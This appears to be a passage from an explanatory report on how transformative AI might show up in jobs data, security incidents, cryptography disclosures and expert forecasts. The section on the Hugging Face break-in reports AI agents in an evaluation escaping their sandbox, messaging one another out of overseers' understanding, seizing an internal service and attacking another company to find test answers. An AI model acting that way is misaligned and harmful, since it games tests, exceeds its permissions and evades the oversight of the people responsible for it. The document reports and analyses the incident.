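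### Earlier transformations in the data

In 1987, the economist Robert Solow remarked that computers were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Economists now call this kind of gap between an impressive technology and weak productivity figures the Solow paradox. Fortune (2026) applied the term to AI in May, when the economy was still expanding with very little job growth but many measures of productivity growth had hardly moved.

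In the computer era, productivity grew slowly for 25 years, then faster from 1995 to 2005. The Chicago Booth article *Why Hasn’t Technology Sped Up Productivity?* reports long delays for earlier technologies too. The steam engines behind America's industrial revolution took nearly 50 years to show up in rising productivity. After the invention of the electric motor and the internal combustion engine, productivity growth stayed below 1.5 percent a year for 25 years, then doubled for a decade from 1915.

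Researchers explain part of the delay between a new technology's arrival and a rise in measured productivity with the *productivity J-curve*, in which statistics first understate growth and then overstate it. For example, a company of 100 people who each produce one unit a year might assign ten of them to redesign its work around a new technology. It then makes only 90 units that year, and measured productivity falls by 10 percent, because the accounts don't count the redesign as an investment. The next year, everyone returns to normal work and the company makes 110 units. Measured productivity rises by 22 percent, although output is only 10 percent higher than before the redesign.

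Anyone who expects an AI boom can use the J-curve to dismiss disappointing data, so it needs supporting evidence. If it applies now, companies must be putting a lot of staff time into reorganizing their work, which should be visible in what their employees are doing. The J-curve also can't explain by itself the decades of weak growth that followed the introduction of steam and electricity, because companies adopted both slowly and the gains came only after new factories were built.

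Accounting changes were also part of the computer story, since the US government began to count software as an investment only in 1999.

Estimates of growth during the British Industrial Revolution changed long after it was over. Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole estimated in 1962 that British income per person grew by about 1.6 percent a year between 1800 and 1830. In 1985, Nicholas Crafts reduced that to about 0.5 percent. Over 30 years, the first rate raises income per person by 61 percent and the second by 16 percent. The earlier estimates had given too much weight to cotton and iron, which grew very fast but were a small part of the economy.

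If Crafts was right, a modern statistical office in Britain in 1830 would have measured slower growth than today's, even after half a century of steam-powered industry. AI may spread faster than steam did, but average growth could again be slow because a few explosively growing industries barely move the total while they are small.

Economists of the time would also have learned little from total output about how people's work was changing. Coyle and Poquiz point out that if they had kept tables of what each industry bought and sold, they would have seen rising purchases of steam engines and rising sales of cotton, but not the factory system that connected the two. To see that, they would have had to count the new factories and the workers moving into the textile towns.

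## Employment and hiring data

Payroll records are today's closest equivalent to a count of workers moving into the textile towns. ADP, the largest payroll company in the United States, serves firms that employ more than 26 million people, and its records include each person's age, job title and salary. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) searched a sample of these records for groups of workers whom AI might affect first. They published the study in August 2025 and revised it a year later with data through June 2026.

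### How the study ranks jobs

The study follows a fixed set of firms from January 2021, with 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees in any month. It matches each employee's job title to an occupation, which has a score for *AI exposure*, an estimate of how much of its work AI could do or speed up.

The main scores come from a 2024 paper by Eloundou and colleagues, in which GPT-4 rated the tasks that make up each occupation. Roughly, a task counts in full if a language model alone could halve the time it takes, and counts as half if the model would need extra software to do so. If a model alone could halve the time for four of an occupation's ten tasks, and could do the same for two more with extra software, the occupation scores (4 + 0.5 × 2)/10, or 0.5.

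Brynjolfsson and colleagues then sort the occupations into fifths, from least to most exposed. *AI and Labor Market Trends* (Chandar 2026) lists proofreaders, court reporters, software developers and customer service representatives among the most exposed. Home health aides are near the bottom. Each fifth contains the same number of occupations, but the most exposed fifth employs 38 percent of the people in the sample.

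Exposure scores measure what AI could do, whether or not any employer uses it. A slump in exposed occupations could therefore have another cause that affects the same kinds of jobs.

### A gap among the young

Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed fifths of occupations. It rose by about 10 percent in the other three. Compared with where it would be if it had kept pace, employment in the exposed jobs stands at

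0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81,

a shortfall of 19 percent. The same measure gave 15 percent in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

The gap is widening, but not faster. It grew by almost half a point a month over the 32 months it took to reach 15 percent, then by about a third of a point a month over the next 11 months. AI models improved greatly in those 11 months. If AI is the cause, the pace probably depends more on how quickly companies reorganize their work than on what the newest model can do.

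Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no economy-wide displacement. Total employment in the sample rose by about 6 percent over the whole period, and by about 4 percent in the most exposed fifth of occupations. Young people in exposed jobs made up about 4 percent of the sample in 2022. If their numbers had grown by 10 percent instead of falling by 11, total employment would be less than 1 percent higher.

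The shortfall came from hiring. Young workers became less likely to leave their jobs after 2022, and the drop was at least as large in highly exposed occupations as in the least exposed. But firms' hiring rate for young workers fell further in the highly exposed occupations. Slower hiring is enough to shrink this age group quickly because workers leave it when they turn 26. Suppose a firm has 100 employees aged 22 to 25, and 25 of them turn 26 each year. If the firm hires 20 replacements a year instead of 25, it will have 80 employees in the group after four years without dismissing anyone.

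The best evidence that AI is involved comes from how people use it. Anthropic publishes data on which tasks people bring to Claude and whether they hand over the whole task or work on it with the model. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment growth was about 10 percentage points lower for each standard deviation increase in how much an occupation's AI use leaned toward handing over whole tasks. The effect shrank steadily with age and was close to zero for people over 40. Occupations where people mostly worked alongside the model showed no such decline. Interest rates or a weak economy would not be expected to produce that pattern.

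Base pay has hardly diverged between jobs that are exposed to AI and jobs that are not. Imas expects the opposite order, with AI affecting wages before employment. However, ADP's base pay data exclude bonuses and shares, which matter most in highly exposed professions, and employers are usually slow to change salaries.

### The latest monthly readings

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab and ADP update the main results every month on a public page, the Canaries Dashboard. These are the changes in employment over a year for people aged 22 to 25:

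| Reading | Most exposed jobs | Least exposed jobs |
|---|---|---|
| June 2026 | −4.3% | 0% |
| July 2026 | −3.0% | 0% |
| October 21 update, women | −5.4% | −3.6% |
| October 21 update, men | −3.1% | +1.1% |

Richardson reports in *Canaries Dashboard* that July was the 34th month in a row in which employment in the exposed jobs was lower than a year earlier. The June figure, from ADP Research, was more than a point worse than July's, so a single month's change means little.

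In the October figures, employment of young women since ChatGPT's release has shrunk by 4.5 percent a year in the jobs most exposed to AI and grown by 1.3 percent a year in the least exposed, a difference of almost 6 percentage points. Over the past year the difference was less than 2 points, because employment of young women also fell in the least exposed jobs. Few people in the sample work in those jobs, so the recent decline there may be noise. It could also mean that the job market for young people is weakening for reasons unrelated to AI.

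### Other explanations

Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results descriptive, and their own checks give reasons for caution, mainly because of differences in education between occupations. Young people's employment grew 18 percentage points less in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI than in the least exposed fifth. Many of the most exposed jobs require a degree, while no occupation in the least exposed fifth has a workforce with more than 35 percent college graduates. Adjusting for each occupation's share of graduates halves the difference to 9 points, which is only marginally significant. The 18-point figure is better if AI is especially good at what colleges teach, because the adjustment then removes part of AI's own effect. The 9-point figure is better if something else hurt graduates, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic.

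Some of the movement also began before ChatGPT. Exposed occupations gained 13 points on the others between 2018–2019 and mid-2020, when office workers could work from home, and have since lost about 30. The first 13 points of that loss reversed the pandemic gain by November 2022, but the other 17 need a different explanation. According to the dashboard's notes, the decline becomes statistically significant only in 2024 with the fullest set of controls, and earlier declines probably had other causes.

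The gap between the most and least exposed fifths is also much smaller in a national survey. Between 2022 and 2024, it was 13 points in the ADP sample and 2 points in the Census Bureau's American Community Survey. The gaps are similar in professional services, information and finance, at 23 and 21 points, but differ in education, health care and public administration, where the Census survey shows young people in exposed jobs doing better than others. Part of the difference comes from a change in how the Census Bureau weights the survey. The 19 percent figure therefore looks sound for white-collar industries, but not for the whole country.

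In *No Widespread Displacement*, a summary of the revision, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) add that estimates accounting for each firm's overall hiring have become more sensitive to technical choices.

A research note from the Stanford Digital Economy Lab summarizes research that reached different conclusions. The Budget Lab at Yale found little relationship between AI exposure and total employment in the government's monthly household survey. Total employment in exposed jobs also barely fell behind in the ADP data used by the Canaries study, so the two findings conflict less than they seem to.

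Lambert and Schindler agree that the share of junior people among new hires has fallen in exposed jobs, but attribute the fall to remote work. A new graduate learns partly by sitting near experienced colleagues, so a firm whose staff work from home has less reason to hire one. Since most jobs that people can do from home are also exposed to AI, the two causes are hard to separate. Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed the same method as closely as they could with payroll records and found that AI exposure still predicted the fall. They suspect the results differ because Lambert and Schindler used online professional profiles and job postings. Remote work also can't easily explain why young people's employment has weakened in exposed jobs that people can't do from home, such as bank teller and receptionist.

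Comparing firms that use AI with firms that don't should be a more direct test. In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard found the same pattern by age, but the changes within firms were unrelated to whether a firm encouraged its staff to use AI. But Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger, using American résumés and job postings, found that junior employment fell sharply at firms that adopted AI compared with those that did not. Neither result is conclusive, because encouraging staff to use a chatbot is a weak measure of how much work AI does, and American firms that adopted AI early may have had other reasons to stop hiring juniors.

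A general slowdown in hiring is perhaps the hardest rival explanation to exclude for the employment gap between young workers in AI-exposed occupations and those in other occupations. Americans have been changing jobs less since 2022, and first-time job seekers suffer most when firms stop recruiting. Exposed occupations usually require a degree, so more of their workers start at 22 or later, and a hiring slump would hit that age group harder in those occupations even without AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues respond that they find a similar gap in jobs that require no degree and among people aged 18 to 21. That is a good reply, though their sample of 18- to 21-year-olds is small.

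### Which source would notice first

| Source | Delay | Main blind spots |
|---|---|---|
| ADP payroll sample | A few weeks | New firms, and most firms with fewer than 10 employees |
| Government survey of employers | About three weeks | Workers' ages and occupations |
| Government survey of households | About three weeks | Small groups, such as young people in one occupation |
| Official counts by occupation | About a year | Anything recent |
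| Online job postings | Days | Whether anyone gets the job |
| Layoff announcements | Days | Hiring freezes and unfilled vacancies |

The government's monthly surveys are too imprecise for this purpose. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026), the survey of employers covers about 622,000 worksites, and a monthly change in total employment has to reach about 122,000 to be statistically significant. For the survey of 60,000 households, the threshold is about 650,000. If the whole economy had the same shortfall of young workers as the ADP sample, which it probably doesn't, about 1.4 million jobs would be missing after 43 months. That is 33,000 a month, far below both thresholds.

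Employment at new companies is also hard to measure. The Bureau of Labor Statistics adds new businesses to its employer survey only twice a year, and in between it estimates their jobs with a model based on past patterns. If new companies used AI to run with half the usual staff, these estimates would be too high until the agency's annual correction against tax records. The ADP sample would miss these companies because it includes only firms with a long history.

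The official counts by occupation avoid most of these problems but arrive late. In May 2026, the government reported that employment in 18 occupations it considers exposed to AI, which together have about 10 million jobs, fell by 0.2 percent in the year to May 2025, while total employment rose by 0.8 percent (Bloomberg Tax, *US Is Starting to See Heavy Job Losses*, 2026). These figures support the ADP data, but they cover a period before most of the AI models in use today were released.

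Job postings are the fastest source of hiring data. Revelio Labs' *AI Labor Market Tracker* (2026) tracks junior and senior postings separately. But companies can advertise jobs they don't seriously intend to fill, and AI makes advertisements easier to write, so postings could rise while hiring fell.

### Layoffs, builders and the November jobs report

*Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs economists counted 208,000 layoffs between May 2023 and October 2026 that companies attributed to AI. That is about 5,000 a month, while US employers usually lay off or dismiss well over a million people a month. The same economists estimated that construction employment tied to data centers was 319,000 jobs above its normal trend. By this comparison, AI has so far created more work for electricians and builders than companies have said it took from office workers.

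The 208,000 includes only announced layoffs that companies attributed to AI. The 319,000 is an estimate that depends on what construction employment would have been without data centers, and those jobs end when the buildings are finished. The difference between the two figures is therefore not AI's net effect on jobs. In June, Goldman's own model estimated that AI was causing a net loss of about 11,000 jobs a month in the industries it affects.

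Announced layoffs attributed to AI also vary widely from month to month. The consulting firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas counted 38,579 in May and 1,265 in October. The figure rose to 20,992 in November, or 28 percent of all announced cuts (Chinese financial news outlet 中财网's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026)). Andy Challenger, an executive at the firm, said that consumer goods makers and insurers, as well as technology companies, were now citing AI (Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026)).

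One company may be behind much of that jump. Procter & Gamble, based in Ohio, announced in November that it would shrink its product-supply workforce by 20 to 30 percent by 2030. According to the *Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld, 2026), consumer goods companies announced 16,807 cuts that month, and Ohio employers announced 15,790, up from 1,380 a year earlier. If most of these cuts are Procter & Gamble's, a plan that will take four years appears in the count as a one-month surge.

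Employers attributed 142,393 announced job cuts to AI in the first 11 months of 2026, up 160 percent from a year earlier, while announced cuts of all kinds fell 41 percent to 692,510. More than half of that fall came from government, which had made exceptionally deep cuts in 2025. But the total outside government also fell, and it should have risen if AI were adding layoffs on top of the ordinary ones. Some companies may be giving a new reason for cuts they would have made anyway, since investors would rather hear about automation than weak sales. Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) describes a sensible test from Challenger and the data firm Lightcast, which is whether the company can name the work that AI will change.

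The November jobs report, published on December 4, could be interpreted in many ways. Employers cut 6,000 jobs when analysts had expected them to add about 90,000, and the government lowered its figures for September and October by 78,000. Yet unemployment fell from 4.1 to 4.0 percent. Rainey (2026) explains in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* that about 178,000 people left the labor force, and people who are not looking for work don't count as unemployed. Manufacturing gained 13,000 jobs and construction 8,000, both helped by AI investment.

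Someone looking for AI's effects could take the 6,000 lost jobs as a sign of automation, the gains in construction as a sign of an AI boom, and the low unemployment rate as a sign that nothing had happened. Carl Weinberg, an economist at High Frequency Economics, called the report "awesomely strong" because he thinks almost everyone who wants a job has one, so employers have few people left to hire. The result differed from the forecast by 96,000, which is within the survey's margin of error. A month earlier, the government reported a gain of 165,000 for October, including 70,000 in professional and business services, where much of the work is exposed to AI.

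### Jobs that never existed

A company can reduce its workforce without laying anyone off, so layoff counts could stay low during a large change. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 claims handlers, and 70 of them leave each year to retire or take other jobs. Normally it replaces them. If AI lets it manage with fewer people and it hires nobody, it will have about 800 handlers after three years without announcing any cuts or laying anyone off.

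Korinek and colleagues use a normal departure rate of about 7 percent of cognitive workers a year. If employers across the economy stopped replacing the workers who left, the number of cognitive jobs would fall by almost a fifth in three years. The United States has about 100 million such jobs, so nearly 20 million could disappear without layoffs.

The people who would have taken those jobs are hard to find in the data. Some look for work and count as unemployed. In October, the household survey counted 778,000 people seeking their first job. Others stay in school, take a job they did not train for, or stop looking. A graduate who wanted to be a programmer and became a barista counts as employed in every official survey.

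Layoffs may lag behind the arrival of transformative AI. Goldman's economist Joseph Briggs found that companies have historically saved layoffs due to automation for recessions, when they need to cut costs anyway (Lichtenberg (2026), *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*). The bank expects the current market, in which firms neither hire nor fire much, to last another year (Lichtenberg (2026), *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026*). A year with few layoffs is therefore weak evidence that transformative AI has not arrived.

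### What a broad transformation would look like

The early stage of a transformation would produce a shortfall of young people in jobs exposed to AI, but so would an ordinary technology that replaced some junior office work. The likelihood ratio is probably not much above 1, so the shortfall would have to spread to be strong evidence of a transformation.

In July, employment of people aged 26 to 30 was down 2.1 percent over the year in highly exposed jobs and up 1.8 percent in the least exposed, a wider gap than for those aged 22 to 25. Much of this could be the same people getting older, rather than the effect spreading to older workers. Someone who failed to get a job as a programmer at 24 in 2023 was 27 in 2026, and is now missing from the older group's employment count. Aging alone cannot extend the gap past age 30 before 2028, since the oldest people in the original group were 25 in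 November 2022. The dashboard shows faint signs of a gap up to age 34, which is a better reason for concern. A clear gap among people in their forties would mean that AI was replacing experienced workers.

Departures would also have to rise. If firms needed to cut employment in exposed occupations by more than about 7 percent a year, they would have to dismiss people, and the separation rate for those jobs in the ADP data should rise before national layoff figures do.

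Official surveys would detect the change in the extreme scenario for 2030, in which unemployment rises by about 8 points, or nearly 14 million people at the present size of the labor force. Spread evenly over three years, that is more than 380,000 people a month, three times the smallest monthly change the employer survey can detect. But in the substantial scenario unemployment stays below 5 percent, so the economy could grow by more than 5 percent a year while jobs reports looked normal.

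Unemployment among college graduates might be the most useful official figure to watch. In October 2026 the rate was 2.6 percent for graduates and 3.8 percent for people with only a high school diploma. If AI displaced office workers on a large scale, the graduate rate should climb toward the high school rate and perhaps pass it. Recessions usually hit people without degrees harder, so the comparison would be especially valuable in a recession, when companies might make ordinary cuts and postponed automation layoffs in the same few months.

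## Security incidents and what governments see

Karnofsky's definition also covers a transformation that came through surveillance or weapons, which would barely show up in jobs figures. Security staff and intelligence agencies are more likely to notice one, because they learn from attacks on real systems and from weaknesses that AI companies report to them privately.

Real attacks can reveal things about a model that tests cannot. In a cybersecurity test, a model attacks targets that the evaluators chose, and usually nobody tries to stop it. In a break-in, it faces working defenses and staff trying to remove it. It may also do things that nobody asked for and no test designer thought of. But a break-in shows only that at least one attempt worked, whereas a test also records failures.

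### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, announced on July 16, 2026 that an intruder had reached some of its internal data and credentials. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an autonomous system of AI agents that carried out many thousands of actions over a weekend. The company detected the attack by using AI to sort its security alerts, but did not know which model the attacker had used.

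Five days later, OpenAI announced that the agents were its own, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. During a cybersecurity evaluation, they had escaped their isolated environment and gone to Hugging Face to look for answers to the evaluation.

So the victim noticed before the company that ran the agents. OpenAI's staff had seen warning signs, however, and OpenAI listed them in a technical report in August:

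| Date, 2026 | Event | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| Around May 26 | Agents get unauthorized internet access and leave messages for each other | A team at OpenAI |
| June 27 | Responders trace a security alert to an evaluation and advise that it need not stop | OpenAI's responders |
| July 5 | Responders find that agents have taken over an internal service, and OpenAI shuts it down | OpenAI's responders |
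| July 7 | Cybersecurity evaluations resume | OpenAI |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face, within days |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces an attack by an unknown AI | The public |
| July 19–20 | OpenAI notices suspicious activity and connects it to the attack | Both companies |
| July 21 | OpenAI identifies its models as the source | The public |

The public learned of the attack five days after it began and of its source ten days after it began. The delay was eight weeks if counted from late May, and little of it came from a lack of data. OpenAI's monitoring raised alerts, but the leaders responsible for responding did not understand the agents' messages to each other. Fox Business' *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week*, which draws on Reuters reporting, adds that OpenAI often runs many tests at once and employees struggle to watch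 them all.

The conclusions an observer should have drawn changed between July 16 and July 21. Hugging Face first thought that the attacker was using either a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed or an open model anyone can download. Either way, criminals would already have had the capability. In fact, an unreleased research model had carried out much of the attack, with OpenAI's usual safeguards switched off for a test. Someone who trusted the first account would have overestimated how far the capability had spread and missed that the agents attacked a company without being told to.

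OpenAI (2026) concluded from the incident that the abilities it measures in tests carry over to real-world settings. That seems right, since the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). But METR, which investigated the incident with Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 agents had communicated with each other and about 700 had joined the attack. Few attackers could afford that many runs of a frontier model, and the break-in does not show how often a single agent would succeed.

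The agents' cooperation may be the more important finding. Imas, Koh and Legg argue that AI's effect on the economy depends on how well agents coordinate, which tests of single agents can't measure. These agents shared tools, sorted messages into categories and resolved conflicts between their actions, using a system that nobody had designed for them. But a break-in is a much easier case for cooperation than running a company, because one agent's discovery immediately helps all the others.

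Outsiders also know less about the warning signs than about the attack. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that the outside investigators were limited to events from July 7 through 13. That period excludes what OpenAI's staff saw in May and June, as well as a separate breach of OpenAI's systems on July 19.

### Why a count of incidents misleads

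It would be convenient to plot the number of such incidents per year and watch for a rise. The number that becomes public is

reports = uses of AI × incidents per use × share of incidents that become public.

Suppose that in one year companies use three times as many AI agents, each task becomes half as likely to cause harm, and the share of incidents that become public doubles. Reports then triple (3 × 0.5 × 2), even though agents have become safer. Of the three factors, only the likelihood of harm per task concerns how AI behaves, and it is the hardest to observe.

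The AI Incident Database, the best-known public count, has all of these problems. A nonprofit runs it, anyone can submit an incident, and most entries are based on news stories. It defines an incident as an *alleged* harm or near harm involving an AI system, so it includes unproven accusations. Stanford University's AI Index counted 233 new incidents in the database for 2024, 56 percent more than for 2023. AI use and journalists' interest in AI both grew quickly that year, so the count could have risen even if AI systems had not become more dangerous.

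Attention also affects when companies disclose their own incidents. Axios noted that Anthropic and Meta did not say their models had hacked real systems during testing until the weeks after the Hugging Face attack. A chart of announcements would therefore show a burst of incidents in late summer, regardless of when they happened. Many more cases are not announced. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR has documented dozens across the major AI companies and wants companies to log them systematically and let independent researchers examine the most serious.

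A legal duty to report incidents would help only if it covered the informative cases. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* describes a bill that two members of Congress introduced on July 23, which would require reports of a short list of events, including ten or more deaths, $100 million in damage or a model hiding its actions from monitoring. The duty would apply only outside structured testing, and OpenAI's agents were taking a structured test when they broke into another company. OpenAI could therefore argue that the bill would not cover the incident its sponsors cited.

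### Whose AI was it?

In the last week of October 2026, hackers stole more than $6.3 billion from Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange. The public knew almost at once because cryptocurrency transfers appear on public ledgers. Within days, the FBI and the Secret Service blamed a North Korean group (Greig, 2026, *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft*). Binance said the preparation took months, so its staff evidently failed to notice it in time.

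Binance said on November 3 that the hackers had used a fake job interview, a tampered developer tool and an AI tool, according to Constantin (2026), in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*. The Korea Herald's *Binance says fake job interviews, AI tool used in $6 bln theft* (2026) reports that the AI tool was Binance's own. Someone who read only that AI had played a part in a record theft might wrongly conclude that North Korea had a powerful new weapon. The security executive Ori Segal argued in The Jerusalem Post that the AI tool was the only novelty and that the rest of the attack needed no AI. Greig also reports thousands of "seemingly automated" transactions to disguise the money, which a simple script can carry out.

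The theft therefore provides almost no information about what AI can do. It is slight evidence of adoption, since a large company had given an AI tool enough access to make it worth hijacking. Ranking AI incidents by damage would put Binance far above Hugging Face, where nobody has reported large losses, even though the Hugging Face incident is more important.

### Four results in cryptography

AI also made progress in attacking *cryptography*, the mathematics used to keep data private and prove who sent it. Outsiders could check some of these results almost immediately, as they could with the mathematical proofs.

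| Target | When the public learned | How outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|
| HAWK, a digital signature scheme | July 28 | Run the attack |
| RSA challenge numbers | September 3 and 19 | Multiply two numbers |
| Lattice problems | November 30 | Read computer-checked proofs |
| Unnamed systems now in use | December 2 | They couldn't |

HAWK, a candidate for a US standard meant to withstand quantum computers, had survived two years of expert review. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported that the company's researchers and an unreleased model had found a way to weaken it significantly. The work took 60 hours and cost about $100,000 in computing. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude* (2026). The cryptographer Matthew Green explains in Cryptography Engineering's *Some notes about Anthropic's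 new results* (2026) that anyone could check the result by running the code against a weakened version of the scheme. Experts have to check subtler results, such as one on a reduced version of the AES cipher that Anthropic published the same day as the HAWK result.

This is good evidence that AI can find things experts have missed, though it would be stronger if anyone knew how hard the experts had looked. No one had yet deployed HAWK, so it had probably attracted far less scrutiny than the ciphers that protect banks.

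The factoring records look more dramatic than they are. RSA, a widely used kind of encryption, relies on the difficulty of finding the two prime numbers that someone multiplied to make a very large one. The public record for a challenge number had stood at 829 bits since 2020. Engineers working with AI agents raised it to 862 bits on September 3 and to 896 on September 19. For a number N, the work required by the best known method grows roughly as

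exp(1.92 × (ln N)^(1/3) × (ln ln N)^(2/3)).

By this formula, 896 bits takes about 7 times as much work as 829. Compared with 896 bits, 1,024 bits takes about 30 times as much work, and the 2,048-bit keys that websites commonly use would take tens of billions of times as much. The agents had adapted existing software to modern chips and run it on idle machines, so the records are evidence that expert engineering has become cheap, not of new mathematics. They put old 1,024-bit keys at risk, but 2,048-bit keys remain out of reach.

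The lattice results did involve new mathematics. Anthropic's four papers included a new quantum attack on some lattice problems, and lattices are the basis of the new standards meant to resist quantum computers. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) explains that outside cryptographers soon judged the attack interesting but no threat to anything in use.

### What the NSA knew

Soghoian, a privacy and security researcher, warns against confusing the lattice papers with unpublished findings that became known the same week. On December 2, three US agencies announced that AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use. The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin 2026, *Feds*). One of them, the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects the government's own, told operators of classified systems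 to speed up their move to the new standards.

Three days later, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI. Researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in the underlying mathematics "in recent months" while testing unreleased models. They had promptly told the government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. The companies withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery.

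That makes the delay impossible to calculate exactly, but *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the private talks began in the summer. The government therefore knew between ten weeks and five and a half months before the public did. According to the article, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told officials that they had not cracked encryption but plausibly could with enough computing power. Figures for jobs, output and interest rates would not have shown any of this.

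Secrecy delays publication indefinitely, but officials had a reason for it. Naming a weak cipher tells every hostile government where to look, and the NSA says that adversaries are already storing encrypted data to read later. According to VandeHei, some intelligence officials feared that China would steal the companies' work. A government can also delay an announcement to avoid starting a panic.

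The partial disclosure caused confusion anyway. *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) reports that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. The head of Cloudflare, a large internet company, wrote that his company had been briefed and that people should assume the main kinds of web encryption were affected (Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). Others tried to infer the secret from the algorithms the NSA had told operators to remove. Soghoian argues that such guesswork leads to rushed upgrades, which can take down important systems, and wants the government to brief independent cryptographers and let them talk.

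Governments also have an incomplete view, because they depend on companies to report what they find. The NSA does examine unreleased models, and VandeHei reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. The NSA may also know whether its many mathematicians had already found these weaknesses, a question Soghoian raises. If they had, the agency could compare the AI's progress with decades of its own secret work. If they hadn't, it has learned that AI can outdo them on at least one problem. Outsiders can't tell which happened, and they would draw very different conclusions about AI from each.

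### When silence stops being evidence

The government also tried to influence what the companies would discover next. According to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026), the NSA asked both companies, weeks before rumors spread online, to pause their cryptography research and to limit later work to a small team that coordinates with the agency. On December 6, Reuters reported that the NSA had already shut the research down and had proposed security clearances and a "first look" at findings, as Soghoian notes. In their joint statement, the companies announced no pause and defended testing models' cryptographic abilities before release. VandeHei could not establish whether every company had complied.

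If such rules last, outsiders will lose an indicator of AI progress. Suppose someone thinks there is a 30 percent chance that AI companies make a major cryptographic discovery in a given quarter. If the companies publish nine in ten such discoveries, a quarter without an announcement should lower that estimate to about 4 percent. If they publish one in ten, the estimate should fall only to 28 percent. Companies could publish fewer results while AI was improving faster than ever, and progress would appear to outsiders to have levelled off.

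Actions are harder to keep secret. Anthropic and OpenAI have moved their deadlines for replacing their own vulnerable cryptography from several years out to the first half of 2027, which is expensive and disruptive. A cryptography researcher interviewed in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (Paoletto, 2026) called an NSA warning of this kind "quite rare". Fear of quantum computers would explain some hurry, but that threat had been known for decades, and the companies moved their deadlines only after making their discoveries.

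The next such clue may come from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which sets civilian cryptography standards and has promised a faster timetable for retiring the old ones. It has not said which algorithms the AI findings affect. If it sets a much earlier deadline for one algorithm than for the others, outsiders will have a good idea of where AI got furthest.

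## Forecasts, expert panels and formal declarations

The NSA's warning left people guessing what AI had done to particular ciphers. Whether transformative AI has arrived is a much broader question, and people may not agree on the answer in time to act on it. Surveys and contracts usually refer instead to *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), roughly AI that can do any work people can do.

### Yudkowsky's fire alarm

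Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of advanced AI since the early 2000s, predicted in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) that agreement would come too late. He began with a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Latané and Darley, who let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Students who were alone responded 75 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for students sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke. Of eight groups of three real students, five did nothing, even when the smoke made them cough. Each student tried to look calm while checking whether the others were worried, so the others saw only calm faces.

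A fire alarm lets people leave a building without looking foolish, because everyone hears it and knows that everyone else has heard it. Yudkowsky thinks it does this even though it is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door. He expected AI to have no such alarm. There would be plenty of warning signs, but none short of a working AGI that everyone would accept.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2017 essay "There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence" gives several reasons to expect no widely accepted sign that AGI is close. Even the people closest to a breakthrough often fail to see it coming. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. Enrico Fermi was 90 percent confident in 1939 that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he oversaw the first one. Researchers also judge how far off AGI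 is by how hard their own work feels, but they are always paid to work on whatever is hard at the time. An impressive result can mean either that AI has advanced or that the task takes less general intelligence than people thought, and anyone who doesn't want to worry can always choose the second explanation. When a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, people learned a little about progress in AI, but mostly that chess takes less general intelligence than they had thought.

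### What happened instead

Yudkowsky expected skeptics in the last years before AGI to point out that no AI wrote computer science papers or held a truly sensible conversation. By late 2026, AI had proved the Unique Games Conjecture and hundreds of millions of people were talking to chatbots, but people still disagreed about whether AGI was near. Skeptics now point to other gaps, such as judgment and the messy work inside companies. This fits the pattern Yudkowsky predicted, though the skeptics may be right about those gaps.

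The computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 came closest to being an alarm for transformative AI, since specialists endorsed it the day after its announcement. They agreed that the theorem was true, but people could still disagree about what the proof meant for the rest of the economy.

Yudkowsky was less accurate in predicting that prestigious heads of AI labs would still be ridiculing the worriers near the end. Company leaders have been among the boldest forecasters, and sixteen Nobel laureates have signed a call to prepare. People can now say in public that AGI may be close without looking foolish, but they still disagree about when it will arrive and what to do. The inaction is therefore probably due less to fear of looking foolish, and more to honest disagreement, than he believed.

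One reader of the essay objected that people obey fire alarms because schools drill them from childhood. If so, governments could pick a somewhat arbitrary sign in advance and practice responding to it. Yudkowsky would probably answer that institutions capable of this would already be preparing. That is a good argument against waiting for a sign, but it doesn't show that drills would fail.

### A panel that votes on arrival

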